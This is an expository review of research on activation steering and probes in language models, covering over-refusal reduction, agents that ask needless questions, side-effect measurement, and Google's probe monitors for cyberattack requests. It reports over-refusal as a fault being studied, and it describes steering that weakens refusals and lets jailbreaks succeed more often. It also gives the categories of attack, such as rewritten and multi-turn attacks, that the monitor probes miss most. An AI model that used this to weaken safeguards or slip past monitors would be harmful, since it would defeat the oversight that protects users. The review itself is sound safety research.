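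In the difficult worlds, a hidden cause makes the two kinds of record disagree. Similarly, if doctors give a helpful drug mainly to their sickest patients, people who take it do worse on average, even though it improves their chances. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

With both observational and experimental records in the prompt, the model got the direction of the effect right in 18 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 19. When Xun erased the observational records, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. The model could evidently use experimental evidence, but the observational records suppressed that ability.

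To locate the suppression, Xun patched activations from a run with the observational records set to zero into the normal run. Patching worked best at the tokens of the observational records in layers 2 and 3. It recovered 0.889 of the difference between the two runs on average, which was 0.563 more than patching the other tokens in the same layers. Only 48 of 608 worlds met the conditions for this test, so the result describes a small, selected subset.

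The localization is also less precise than it may seem from the 0.889. Replacing everything that early layers have computed from the records is much like erasing the records, so it identifies the responsible part of the prompt but hardly narrows down the components. The earlier paper searched for a small set of heads and MLPs, but the best eight recovered only 0.20, not clearly better than a random set.

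### A gate that never fired where it was needed

The full system had to work without labels showing which worlds were difficult. Its gate was a linear probe on activations from the located layers, trained to predict whether zeroing the observational records would noticeably change the answer. If the gate fired, the system added a fixed steering vector. Xun trained three versions of the probe on 40 worlds, each with a different random seed, and archived the pass marks and the wording of each possible conclusion before collecting the test data.

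On the validation worlds, the gate fired in none of the ordinary worlds and in half of those that needed help. But each validation set had only eight worlds, of which perhaps two needed help. Zero false alarms in about six ordinary worlds is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

On the test worlds, the three versions fired on 44, 44 and 47 of 640 ordinary outputs, or about 7% each. The permitted maximum was 2%. They fired on none of the 2,400 outputs from the worlds where steering was needed, so the system gave the same answers there as the unmodified model, including the wrong direction in 25 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative.

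Average accuracy can hide such a failure. If 100 of 10,000 outputs needed help, a gate with these error rates would be correct on about 93% of the other 9,900 and on none of the 100, for an overall accuracy of 92%. AUROC could also be high. About 7% of ordinary cases scored above every case that needed help, but if all the cases that needed help scored above the remaining 93%, the AUROC would still be 0.93. The firing counts alone don't show that the gate's whole ranking was reversed, although Xun calls the gate inverted.

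The measures of side effects didn't reveal the problem either, because the system barely changed behaviour in ordinary worlds and so passed that check easily. In the first note on the experiment, Xun blamed the steering vector for disturbing the model without helping it. Only the records for individual outputs showed that the system had never added the vector in the worlds that mattered.

An earlier, nonlinear probe had already generalized poorly. It had an AUROC of 0.962 at telling kinds of worlds apart, but only 0.366 on the worst kind left out of training. On CLadder, a benchmark of textbook causal problems, it scored between 0.02 and 0.29, far below chance. Xun recorded this as a failure and then built the gate from a simpler probe, but did not run a comparable test on new kinds of worlds before the final test.

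### Gates that fire too often or at the wrong moments

Other gates have failed by firing almost all the time. Liu tried steering medical exam answers only at tokens where a probe predicted a wrong answer. The probe was trained on the last token of finished answers, and it flagged 93% of tokens in the middle of an answer for steering. Gating reduced the loss in accuracy from 8 percentage points to 3, and other versions of the gate gave no reliable gain. A gate rebuilt for *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) fired on 98% of tokens, which made it practically the same as constant steering.

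*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows that a gate can also fail when its detector has a respectable AUROC and fires at a moderate rate. Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B to devote less text to rechecking its work on mathematics problems. The gate was meant to pause the steering whenever the model was about to begin a check that would correct a wrong answer.

The probe's AUROC was 0.84, but only 769 of 150,501 paragraph breaks (0.5%) came before a useful check. With its threshold set so that it fired at 10% of breaks, the probe caught 37% of those 769. About 2% of its firings were therefore correct (0.5% × 37% / 10%).

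Vitenko compared the gate with a matched control that paused at random places about equally often. Accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random pauses, a difference within the margin of error. Random pauses also saved more text (29.5% versus 20.1%), because the gate mostly protected checks that changed nothing.

### Steering Xun's model without the gate

Xun's gate never fired in the worlds that needed help, so the test could not show whether steering would have worked there. Xun then removed the gate and steered every output. For each prompt, the new vector was the average activation with the observational records set to zero minus the average with them present.

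The score came from fitting a line to the model's predictions:

predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0, and the pass mark for b was 0.08. The last column of the table is calculated as −b/a.

| Steering strength | a | b | True effect at which the predicted sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.824 | 0.382 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.311 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.264 | −0.46 |

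Steering reduced a and b in the same proportion, so on the fitted line it only shrank every prediction by about 30%. For a true effect of −0.3, the line gives a prediction of +0.13 without steering and +0.09 at full strength, which is still the wrong sign. Xun instead describes the falling b as movement in the right direction that levels off too early. The number of reversed worlds fell from 25 to 21, but the shrinkage could also explain this drop, because a prediction counted only if it differed from zero by more than 0.05.

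Xun's conclusion that no linear direction at this site can release the ability is broader than the experiment supports, because the experiment tried only two strengths and one way of building a vector for each prompt. A fixed vector did about as well as the prompt-specific ones. Both kinds of vector used averages over all the observational tokens, whereas the successful transplant replaced each token's activations separately.

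The pass mark may also have been impossible to reach. The test worlds appear to be the CLadder worlds from the earlier paper, since the counts of positive and negative effects match. In that paper, even a sister model trained and tested on experimental records alone had a b of 0.233. Xun's explanation was that both models had learned to expect a positive effect because every training world had one. Releasing the suppressed ability wouldn't remove that expectation.

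The comparison omits a simpler alternative, which is to use the model's answer from a run with the observational records set to zero. The ungated system already performed that run as its second pass through the model.

### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, had more success with a gate. They studied agents, language models that carry out tasks, in a small artificial workspace. The agent receives an instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. They paired each instruction with two alternative lists, one that makes the request clear and one that makes it ambiguous.

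Four of the five models asked a question on 84 to 90% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, did so on 36%. The researchers had screened 13 model families and kept only those that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted directly, because their method needs examples of both.

The labels came from a fixed rule with access to the intended item, not from human interventions, despite the paper's title. The rule marked each needless question as an error. The researchers used these data to train two probes at the last token before the reply. One predicts whether the model is about to ask a question, and the other predicts whether the request is ambiguous.

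The first of these probes had an AUROC of nearly 1.0 in every model. Zavattari and colleagues give this little weight, since a classifier using only the content of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen2.5-3B. For a causal test, they set the activations' reading along the probe's direction to a chosen value t:

h′ = h + (t − h·d)d

where d has length 1. Suppose the reading averages 4 when the model asks and −2 when it acts. The mild version sets it to −2, and the strong version goes past that by the full gap of 6, to −8.

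On held-out needless questions, the strong version switched the model's preference from asking to acting in 72 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In Qwen, the rate was 97% at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and zero at layer 20. Random directions switched at most 1 of 74 cases, but the researchers tested them only with the mild version, so the 97% has no matched control. The fair comparison for Qwen uses the mild version, where the steering direction switched 15 of 74 cases and random directions switched none.

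Setting the ambiguity probe's reading to "clear" changed Qwen's behavior in at most 1 of 74 cases. The probe already classified most of these requests as clear, so a better ambiguity detector inside the model would probably not have stopped the questions.

### Results of the gated system

The gate fires only if one of the two probes classifies the request as clear and the other predicts that the model will ask a question. The system then makes a single change at the token before the reply. Zavattari and colleagues set the pass criteria in advance, though they recorded them only in their own notes. They tested the system on Qwen with three refits, each on 200 new scenarios.

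| | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, no steering | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Corrections, gated steering | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrections, prompt instruction | 80 | 66 | 82 |
| All errors, no steering | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| All errors, gated steering | 24 | 17 | 16 |

The corrections come from a simulated supervisor that watches only some of the episodes, and fewer as it finds fewer errors. The total number of errors is therefore a better measure than the number of corrections. It fell by 74 to 83%, which is still a large effect. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions did not help in any refit, but this tested only one wording.

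A human evaluation supports the result. An annotator who was not an author of the paper judged 60 shuffled episodes without being told which ones came from the steered model. Steering reduced the need for corrections by 81% according to the annotator and by 87% according to the rule. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, or 0.79 before the researchers corrected three keying errors. The evaluation checked the rule's verdicts only on episodes from the artificial workspace.

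The evidence on retained abilities is mixed. Qwen asked 2 to 4 fewer legitimate questions out of about 93. The number of ambiguous requests it acted on without asking rose from 8 to 11, 6 to 8 and 5 to 9 out of about 100. Acting without asking is a worse error than asking a needless question, because the agent may send the wrong draft, but the scoring weights the two equally. Scores on a general ability test did not change, but the test had only 12 items. Across the three refits, the gate fired on 2 of this test's 36 unrelated trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

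### A style direction that worked better

On Gemma 2 2B, a control outperformed the method. The control was a style direction, which the researchers built by contrasting activations under an instruction to always ask with those under an instruction to never ask. It contains no information about whether a request is clear. Behind the same gate, the style direction reduced the supervisor's workload by 89%, while the direction learned from errors reduced it by 63%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in Gemma but at most 0.12 in Qwen, where the style direction had no effect behind the gate.

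Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the gate makes the system selective and that the best direction depends on the model. This is plausible, because a direction that discourages questions would also suppress legitimate ones without a gate. However, they report neither an ungated run nor a random gate like Vitenko's, so they have not measured how much the gate contributes. The success on Gemma is also no evidence that the learned direction represents the decision about a particular request.

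### Fine-tuning on the same corrections

Gated steering needs probes running alongside the model, so the researchers also tried to make the change permanent. They fine-tuned each model on the rule's corrections, either in the layers around the located site or in all layers. To pass, a fine-tuned model had to halve both the corrections and the supervisor's workload, and lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and at most 5 points on a 50-item ability test.

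| Model | Refits passed, located layers only | Refits passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training all layers removed too many legitimate questions on Qwen, while training only the located layers on Gemma produced a model that never asked anything. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which method would work better, one based on the cosine with the style direction and the other on the depth of the located site, but both failed on new models. Good localization therefore did not show where to train, much as causal tracing did not show where to edit facts.

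Fine-tuning also reduced the workload more than steering did. In one comparison on the same Qwen scenarios, the workload per episode was 0.385 with gated steering, 0.225 after training the located layers, and 0.205 after training all layers. The unmodified model's workload was at least 1.40.

### The test that only one gate faced

Xun's failure showed up in a count of how often the gate fired in the worlds that needed help, which differed in kind from its training data. Zavattari and colleagues' gate has not been tested this way. Its test scenarios were new, but they came from the same generator as its training data, with the same short instructions and three-item lists. Real requests are longer and messier, and the probe might misjudge which ones are clear. If it classified clear requests as ambiguous, the gate would stay off and the agent would keep asking needless questions, while the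 opposite mistake would cause the gate to force the agent to guess. Checking for this would require running the gate on real work logs and counting the two kinds of mistake separately.

In Xun's study, decoding passes on the small validation sets but fails in the worlds that needed help. Localization passes for the observational-record tokens but not for any small set of components. Steering fails with the gate, and also without it at the strengths tested. The off-target check passes for ordinary worlds, but Xun did not test other tasks. In Zavattari and colleagues' study of Qwen, decoding, localization and gated steering pass within the artificial workspace, although the strong version of the intervention lacks a matched control. The off-target check is incomplete because wrong guesses increased slightly and the ability test was very small. The researchers did not test the gate under distribution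 shift.

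## Fewer needless refusals: steering that succeeds and does harm elsewhere

Distribution shift can also expose harm from an ungated steering vector. The clearest case concerns over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to refuse such requests less often. Most of their methods succeeded, and the models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. But jailbreaks worked on the steered models considerably more often than before.

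### Three kinds of specificity

In the sign-error study, steering harmed the target behaviour itself by breaking correct minus signs. Goyal and Daumé looked for harm beyond the target behaviour and divided specificity into three kinds.

| Kind | Question | Test in the over-refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| General | Do unrelated abilities survive? | Fluency, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) |
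| Control | Do closely related behaviours survive? | Safe answers to openly harmful requests |
| Robust | Do those related behaviours survive distribution shift? | Safe answers to jailbreaks |

Of twelve earlier steering papers they reviewed, eight checked fluency or general performance. One checked a related behaviour, another did so in part, and none checked the third kind.

Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of finding a direction. The first two use the difference of means and the weights of a linear probe. The third, SSV, trains a vector directly to make the wanted answers more probable, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines that objective with a probe's. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, starts with the direction that separates over-refused requests from ordinary harmless ones, removes some of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and projects the result out of the activations.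 To help the other four methods preserve justified refusals too, they added examples of such refusals to those methods' training data.

The table shows the results for the difference of means, calculated by adding the reported changes to the unsteered scores. A safety classifier judged whether answers were safe.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe on openly harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
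|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety on jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The losses were 19 to 30 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 to 18 in Qwen, 8 to 15 in Llama-3.2-3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma. The paper's text gives larger figures, such as 35 to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, because it divides each loss by the unsteered score. Leaving the justified refusals out of the training examples made little difference to these results.

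The first two kinds of specificity held less firmly than the paper's summary suggests. The only statistically significant loss of general ability came from SSV in Qwen, where MMLU fell from 62% to 33%. But a loss that is not significant on 500 questions may still be real, and Goyal and Daumé set no limit on how much loss they would accept. Safety on openly harmful requests fell by 10 points with the probe direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and by 7 or 8 points with three of the methods in Llama-3.2-3B. The check on these requests was also easier to pass than the check for the third kind of specificity, because Goyal and Daumé had chosen each steering strength partly by how well the model kept refusing them.

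They attribute the third failure to the model representing jailbreaks much as it represents harmless requests. The two groups lay close together in a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations. Suppose a model refuses whenever some reading is above 0, and that openly harmful requests have a reading of 6, while jailbreaks and over-refused harmless requests both have a reading of 1. Subtracting 2 from every reading moves the openly harmful requests to 4, so the model still refuses them. It moves the other two groups to −1, so the model answers the jailbreaks as well as the harmless requests. Any fixed shift along this direction that stops the model from refusing one of these two groups also stops it from refusing the other.

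This is plausible, but a plot of two dimensions out of thousands can't show that no direction separates the groups. Goyal and Daumé also used only the unsteered model as a baseline. They didn't test random directions of equal length, so we don't know how much any steering vector of that length would have reduced safety.

They found a similar pattern when they steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from what they had learned in training. If the text says that Duke won the 1994 US college basketball championship, the model should answer "Duke", even if it learned in training that Arkansas won. Steering raised the share of such answers in Llama-3.1-8B from 35% to between 52 and 57%, and accuracy without any text hardly changed. But when the text was on the right topic but irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21 and 25%. The vector apparently made the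 model rely more on any text it received, whether or not it was relevant, and only this last test included texts that the model should have ignored.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

Goyal and Daumé knew which related behaviour to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common such side effects are. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They then steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

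The result is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the average change in the measured behaviour's score as the steering strength goes from one end of its usable range to the other. If a vector for thoroughness lowers the concision score by 0.1 per unit of strength, and the text stays intelligible over a range of 3 units, the entry is −0.3.

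Between 33 and 50% of the off-diagonal entries were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variance lay along an axis from elaborate to terse answers, so many vectors were partly changing how much the model wrote. Safety-related behaviours did not follow one pattern across the model families.

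A small cosine between a steering vector and the vector for a behaviour that matters, such as refusal, does not in general mean that steering will interfere little with that behaviour, though this is a common assumption. Ong and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both orders, so it cannot predict effects with opposite signs. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. The best similarity measure they tried explained at most 23% of the variance, and similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

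Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect of i on j = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector, r_j is a probe for the other behaviour a few layers later, and W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at the probe's layer. They fitted W and the probes to at most 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model.

The forecasts were more accurate than the plain cosine but still rough. For vectors or behaviours left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Two halves of the actual measurements correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less well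 than a simple average of how much each behaviour moved under other vectors, although that average requires a measured matrix. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that probes could recognize well. Such forecasts can help researchers decide what to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace testing.

The scores depend on the language model that assigned them. A second model gave closely matching scores, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of fifteen main behaviours.

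Concern about such effects dates back to at least 2024, when Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a case study in using SAE features to reduce social bias. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, list it among the evidence that concepts are entangled, so steering one can alter others. Goyal and Daumé cite it for the finding that feature steering can degrade a model's capabilities.

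### Comparing methods at equal effect or equal disturbance

A method can look harmless simply because it has little effect. Suppose methods A and B both reduce needless refusals but also lower accuracy on unrelated questions. These invented figures show both changes in percentage points.

| Strength | A: fewer refusals | A: accuracy lost | B: fewer refusals | B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
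| Low | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 20 | 4 | 20 | 1.5 |
| High | 30 | 9 | 30 | 4 |

B loses less than A in every row when the two are compared at equal effect. But if A's default strength is low and B's is high, a comparison at default settings shows A losing 1 point and B losing 4, which makes A look safer.

A matched comparison holds one quantity equal across methods and compares them on the others. Researchers can match the target effect and measure which method does less harm, which is what someone choosing a method needs to know. Or they can match the size of the change to the activations and measure which method produces more of the target effect, which is a better test of whether a particular direction or feature is special.

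Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* how much the answer can depend on the matching. They compared two ways of weakening refusal in Gemma 2 9B: switching off SAE features at a single layer, and using an ordinary steering direction at every layer. The "effect" in the table is the share of harmful requests that the model then answered coherently.

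| What they held equal | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default strengths) | The SAE method kept more knowledge (69% against 63% on MMLU) but had half the effect (15% against 31%) |
| Target effect | No clear difference in effect; the SAE method lost more ability at the highest of the three levels |
| Total disturbance | The SAE method had 7 to 10 points more effect |
| Disturbance and layer | The SAE method had 3 to 29 points less effect |

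The last two rows differ because steering at all layers divides the same total steering strength among them. If the total is 4 and the model has 40 layers, each layer receives 0.1, while a method that acts at one layer applies all 4 there. When Luo and colleagues applied the ordinary direction at the same single layer as the SAE features, the SAE features' advantage reversed. The SAE method also did much better than a direction spread over all layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 27B, but Luo and colleagues did not run the same-layer comparison on those models, so those advantages may also come from the difference in strength per layer.

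Matching on effect also requires measuring the effect correctly. At the strongest SAE setting, an automatic judge counted garbled text as harmful answers. A person read 30 of the answers it had counted as harmful, and all 30 were garbled. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one judge counted 48% of the answers at one SAE setting as harmful, while a second judge, which checked whether the answer fulfilled the request, counted 1%.

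The over-refusal study compared its methods at separately tuned strengths, so its ranking of them is uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, SSV reduced safety on jailbreaks the least, but it also gained only 4 points on the first set of harmless requests and made the model refuse more on a second, harder set. The comparison is fairer in Qwen, where three methods each gained 10 points on the first set. They lost 14, 16 and 18 points of safety on jailbreaks, so no method had a clear advantage.

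### Curves of effect against side effects

Researchers can test each method at many strengths, rather than matching methods at one point, and plot its side effects against its intended effect. Yang and colleagues did this for 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They steered the models to work one of 500 concepts into an answer, and a language model scored the result from 0 to 2. For side effects, they averaged the losses on eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety, with each loss expressed as a fraction of the measure's possible range.

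Every activation steering method that had a larger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. The best-known trade-off in the results comes from A-PSR, which learns directions at every layer and varies the strength from token to token. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points and worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

The conclusion does not depend on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of draws for each model, no method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, the figures were 89% and 92%.

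A serious loss on one measure can still have little effect on the average. If the other ten measures did not change, a 28-point fall in safety, like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, would raise the average loss by only about 2.5 points. The task also requires a concept even where it doesn't belong, so some loss of relevance is inevitable. This requirement favours prompting, because a prompt can state it directly.

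Yang and colleagues also tested distribution shift by building the interventions in English and applying them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows three of the results for the smaller Gemma, with both scores on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
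| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The intended effect carried over to the new languages, but answers lost more relevance there for 11 of the 13 methods compared. As with over-refusal, testing only whether the steering still worked on new inputs would have missed the extra harm.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses the curve to set a rule for choosing a strength. Raj studied difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He steered each behaviour in both directions in each model, which gave 56 cases. He chose the layer by its effect on behaviour. He then ruled out strengths whose loss on three ability tests exceeded a set limit, and chose the one with the largest effect from the rest. To be cautious, he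 applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. He then froze the settings and tested them on new questions.

| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions for both behaviour and ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

The effect on behaviour carried over almost entirely to new questions, where the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the selection data. At the strictest budget, most failures came from the ability tests. Raj notes that some of these failures may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

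As a strong matched control, he also compared each vector with random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The random directions had almost no effect on the target. The vectors were therefore specific in one sense, but they still damaged abilities the budget did not cover. With settings chosen for a 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10 points on average, although that test had only 64 questions and the loss was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

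Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions. In free text, steering against hallucination and steering towards it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy and towards it both worked as intended. A curve based on multiple-choice answers can therefore be inaccurate about the benefit of steering as well as the harm.

### Methods meant to reduce side effects

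One response is to change how the push is applied. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose COAST, which looks for the least disruptive way to bring the activations h into line with a target direction d. With both rescaled to length 1, it searches for new activations x, also of length 1, that minimize

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to d·x = c

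where c is the chosen cosine with the target. The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so it plays much the same role as the matrix C in ROME. If ordinary activations have a mean square of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the axes are uncorrelated, a change of a given size costs four times as much along the first. COAST therefore prefers changes in directions that ordinary text uses little.

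At the same target effect, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain vector addition. Most of this gain may come from keeping the activations at their original length, because Slerp, a simpler method that also does so, performed about equally well. Slerp rotates the activations straight towards the target without using Σ. Averaged over all strengths, COAST and Slerp differed by at most about 2 points in effect and 0.3 points in accuracy across four models, and neither was consistently better.

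Nguyen and colleagues also report correlations below −0.9 between their measure of damage and accuracy. These correlations are weaker support than they seem because damage and accuracy both change as steering gets stronger, and almost any measure of steering strength would probably correlate with accuracy too. Their steering aimed to remove refusal, and they checked only general abilities for harm. COAST has therefore been checked with only the first of the three kinds of test, which over-refusal steering mostly passed anyway.

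Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, instead change the part of the model that is steered. They replace one MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP's output using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They train it for three goals at once: steering should strengthen the target behaviour, it should leave answers to harmful requests unchanged, and the unsteered model should behave as before. They then freeze the transcoder and fit an ordinary steering vector to its features.

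The target was corrigibility, a stated willingness to accept correction. The protection training used harmful requests from one dataset, and the test used three others. The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors at a fixed strength.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: unsteered | Steered | Steered with STR | Corrigible answer: unsteered | Steered | Steered with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
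| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 14.5% | 77.1% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 14.4% | 76.7% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% | 73.2% | 81.5% | 84.1% |

In Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering raised the probability of the corrigible answer by 3 points and quadrupled the share of harmful requests that the model answered. STR removed nearly all of that harm with a similar effect on the target behaviour. It also helped vectors trained only on the target behaviour. Adding STR to OPIUM, a steering method with its own protection against side effects, made a large difference in both Gemma models but no clear difference in Llama.

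Part of the benefit comes from the transcoder rather than from steering. Installing it in Gemma-3-12B raised the probability of the corrigible answer by 5 points before any steering, nearly half of the total gain of 11. The experiments cover one target behaviour and one protected behaviour, while Ong and colleagues' vectors typically affected more than 20 other behaviours. The three test datasets were new to the model, but they were a milder shift than the jailbreaks that defeated the over-refusal methods. Applying Goyal and Daumé's third test to STR would show whether the protection holds where it is most needed.

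In the over-refusal study, every method except SSV passes the steering stage; SSV's gains were inconsistent. The methods mostly pass the off-target check for general abilities and openly harmful requests, but fail it for jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé did not test decoding or localization. COAST passes the off-target check for general abilities, but its effect on related behaviours is untested. STR passes the check for harmful requests from new datasets, but Yu and colleagues did not test it on jailbreaks.

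## Probes and steering in use at AI companies

Most of the cases so far involved modest-sized open models, and the interventions never reached users. AI companies apply the same tools to their own products, mainly for two purposes. They use probes to monitor for dangerous requests, and they use steering before release to test how a model behaves when it is less likely to identify its situation as a test. Monitoring, as in the triage case, requires only that the decoding claim be true, while a steering test also requires that the steering work and change little else.

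### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough alone, and having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost. A probe is much cheaper because it reads activations Gemini already computes.

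The probe takes the residual stream at one middle layer. A small neural network processes the vector at each token, and the probe combines the results into one score for the whole input and raises an alarm if that score passes a threshold. Combining the results is difficult for long inputs, and Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens. Suppose the probe averages the token scores, a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 500 tokens, the average is (500 − 400)/500 = 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the request.

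Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 500-token input has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token input has a 59% chance. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less.

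The table shows how probes with different ways of combining tokens did on long inputs. All except the last learned only from short ones.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

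Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Small design changes had large effects too. One variant of the highest-token probe flagged 82% of benign long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues tested the selected probe on nine kinds of input that differed from the data they had used to train it and set its threshold. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same inputs.

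| Test inputs | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign inputs flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
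| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's overall error is 2.6%, but this is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but it also means a probe can miss more than 40% of the rewritten attacks and still have a low overall error. According to the paper's text, one of the probes outperformed all the language models, but in its results table Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0%) and Pro (2.2%) have lower errors than every probe.

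The main argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. It also works well as a first stage. If the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combination has a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that such a combination can outperform Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost.

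Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic proposed a probe that takes the highest value of a moving average over tokens, and used it as the first stage before a language model. According to Kramár and colleagues, that system kept most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone. When Google's researchers trained a probe of this type on their own data, it missed 1.7% of attacks in long inputs but flagged 13.6% of benign long inputs. They did not compare their probes with a newer Anthropic design that reads every layer.

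Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from prepared test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes miss attacks or raise false alarms.

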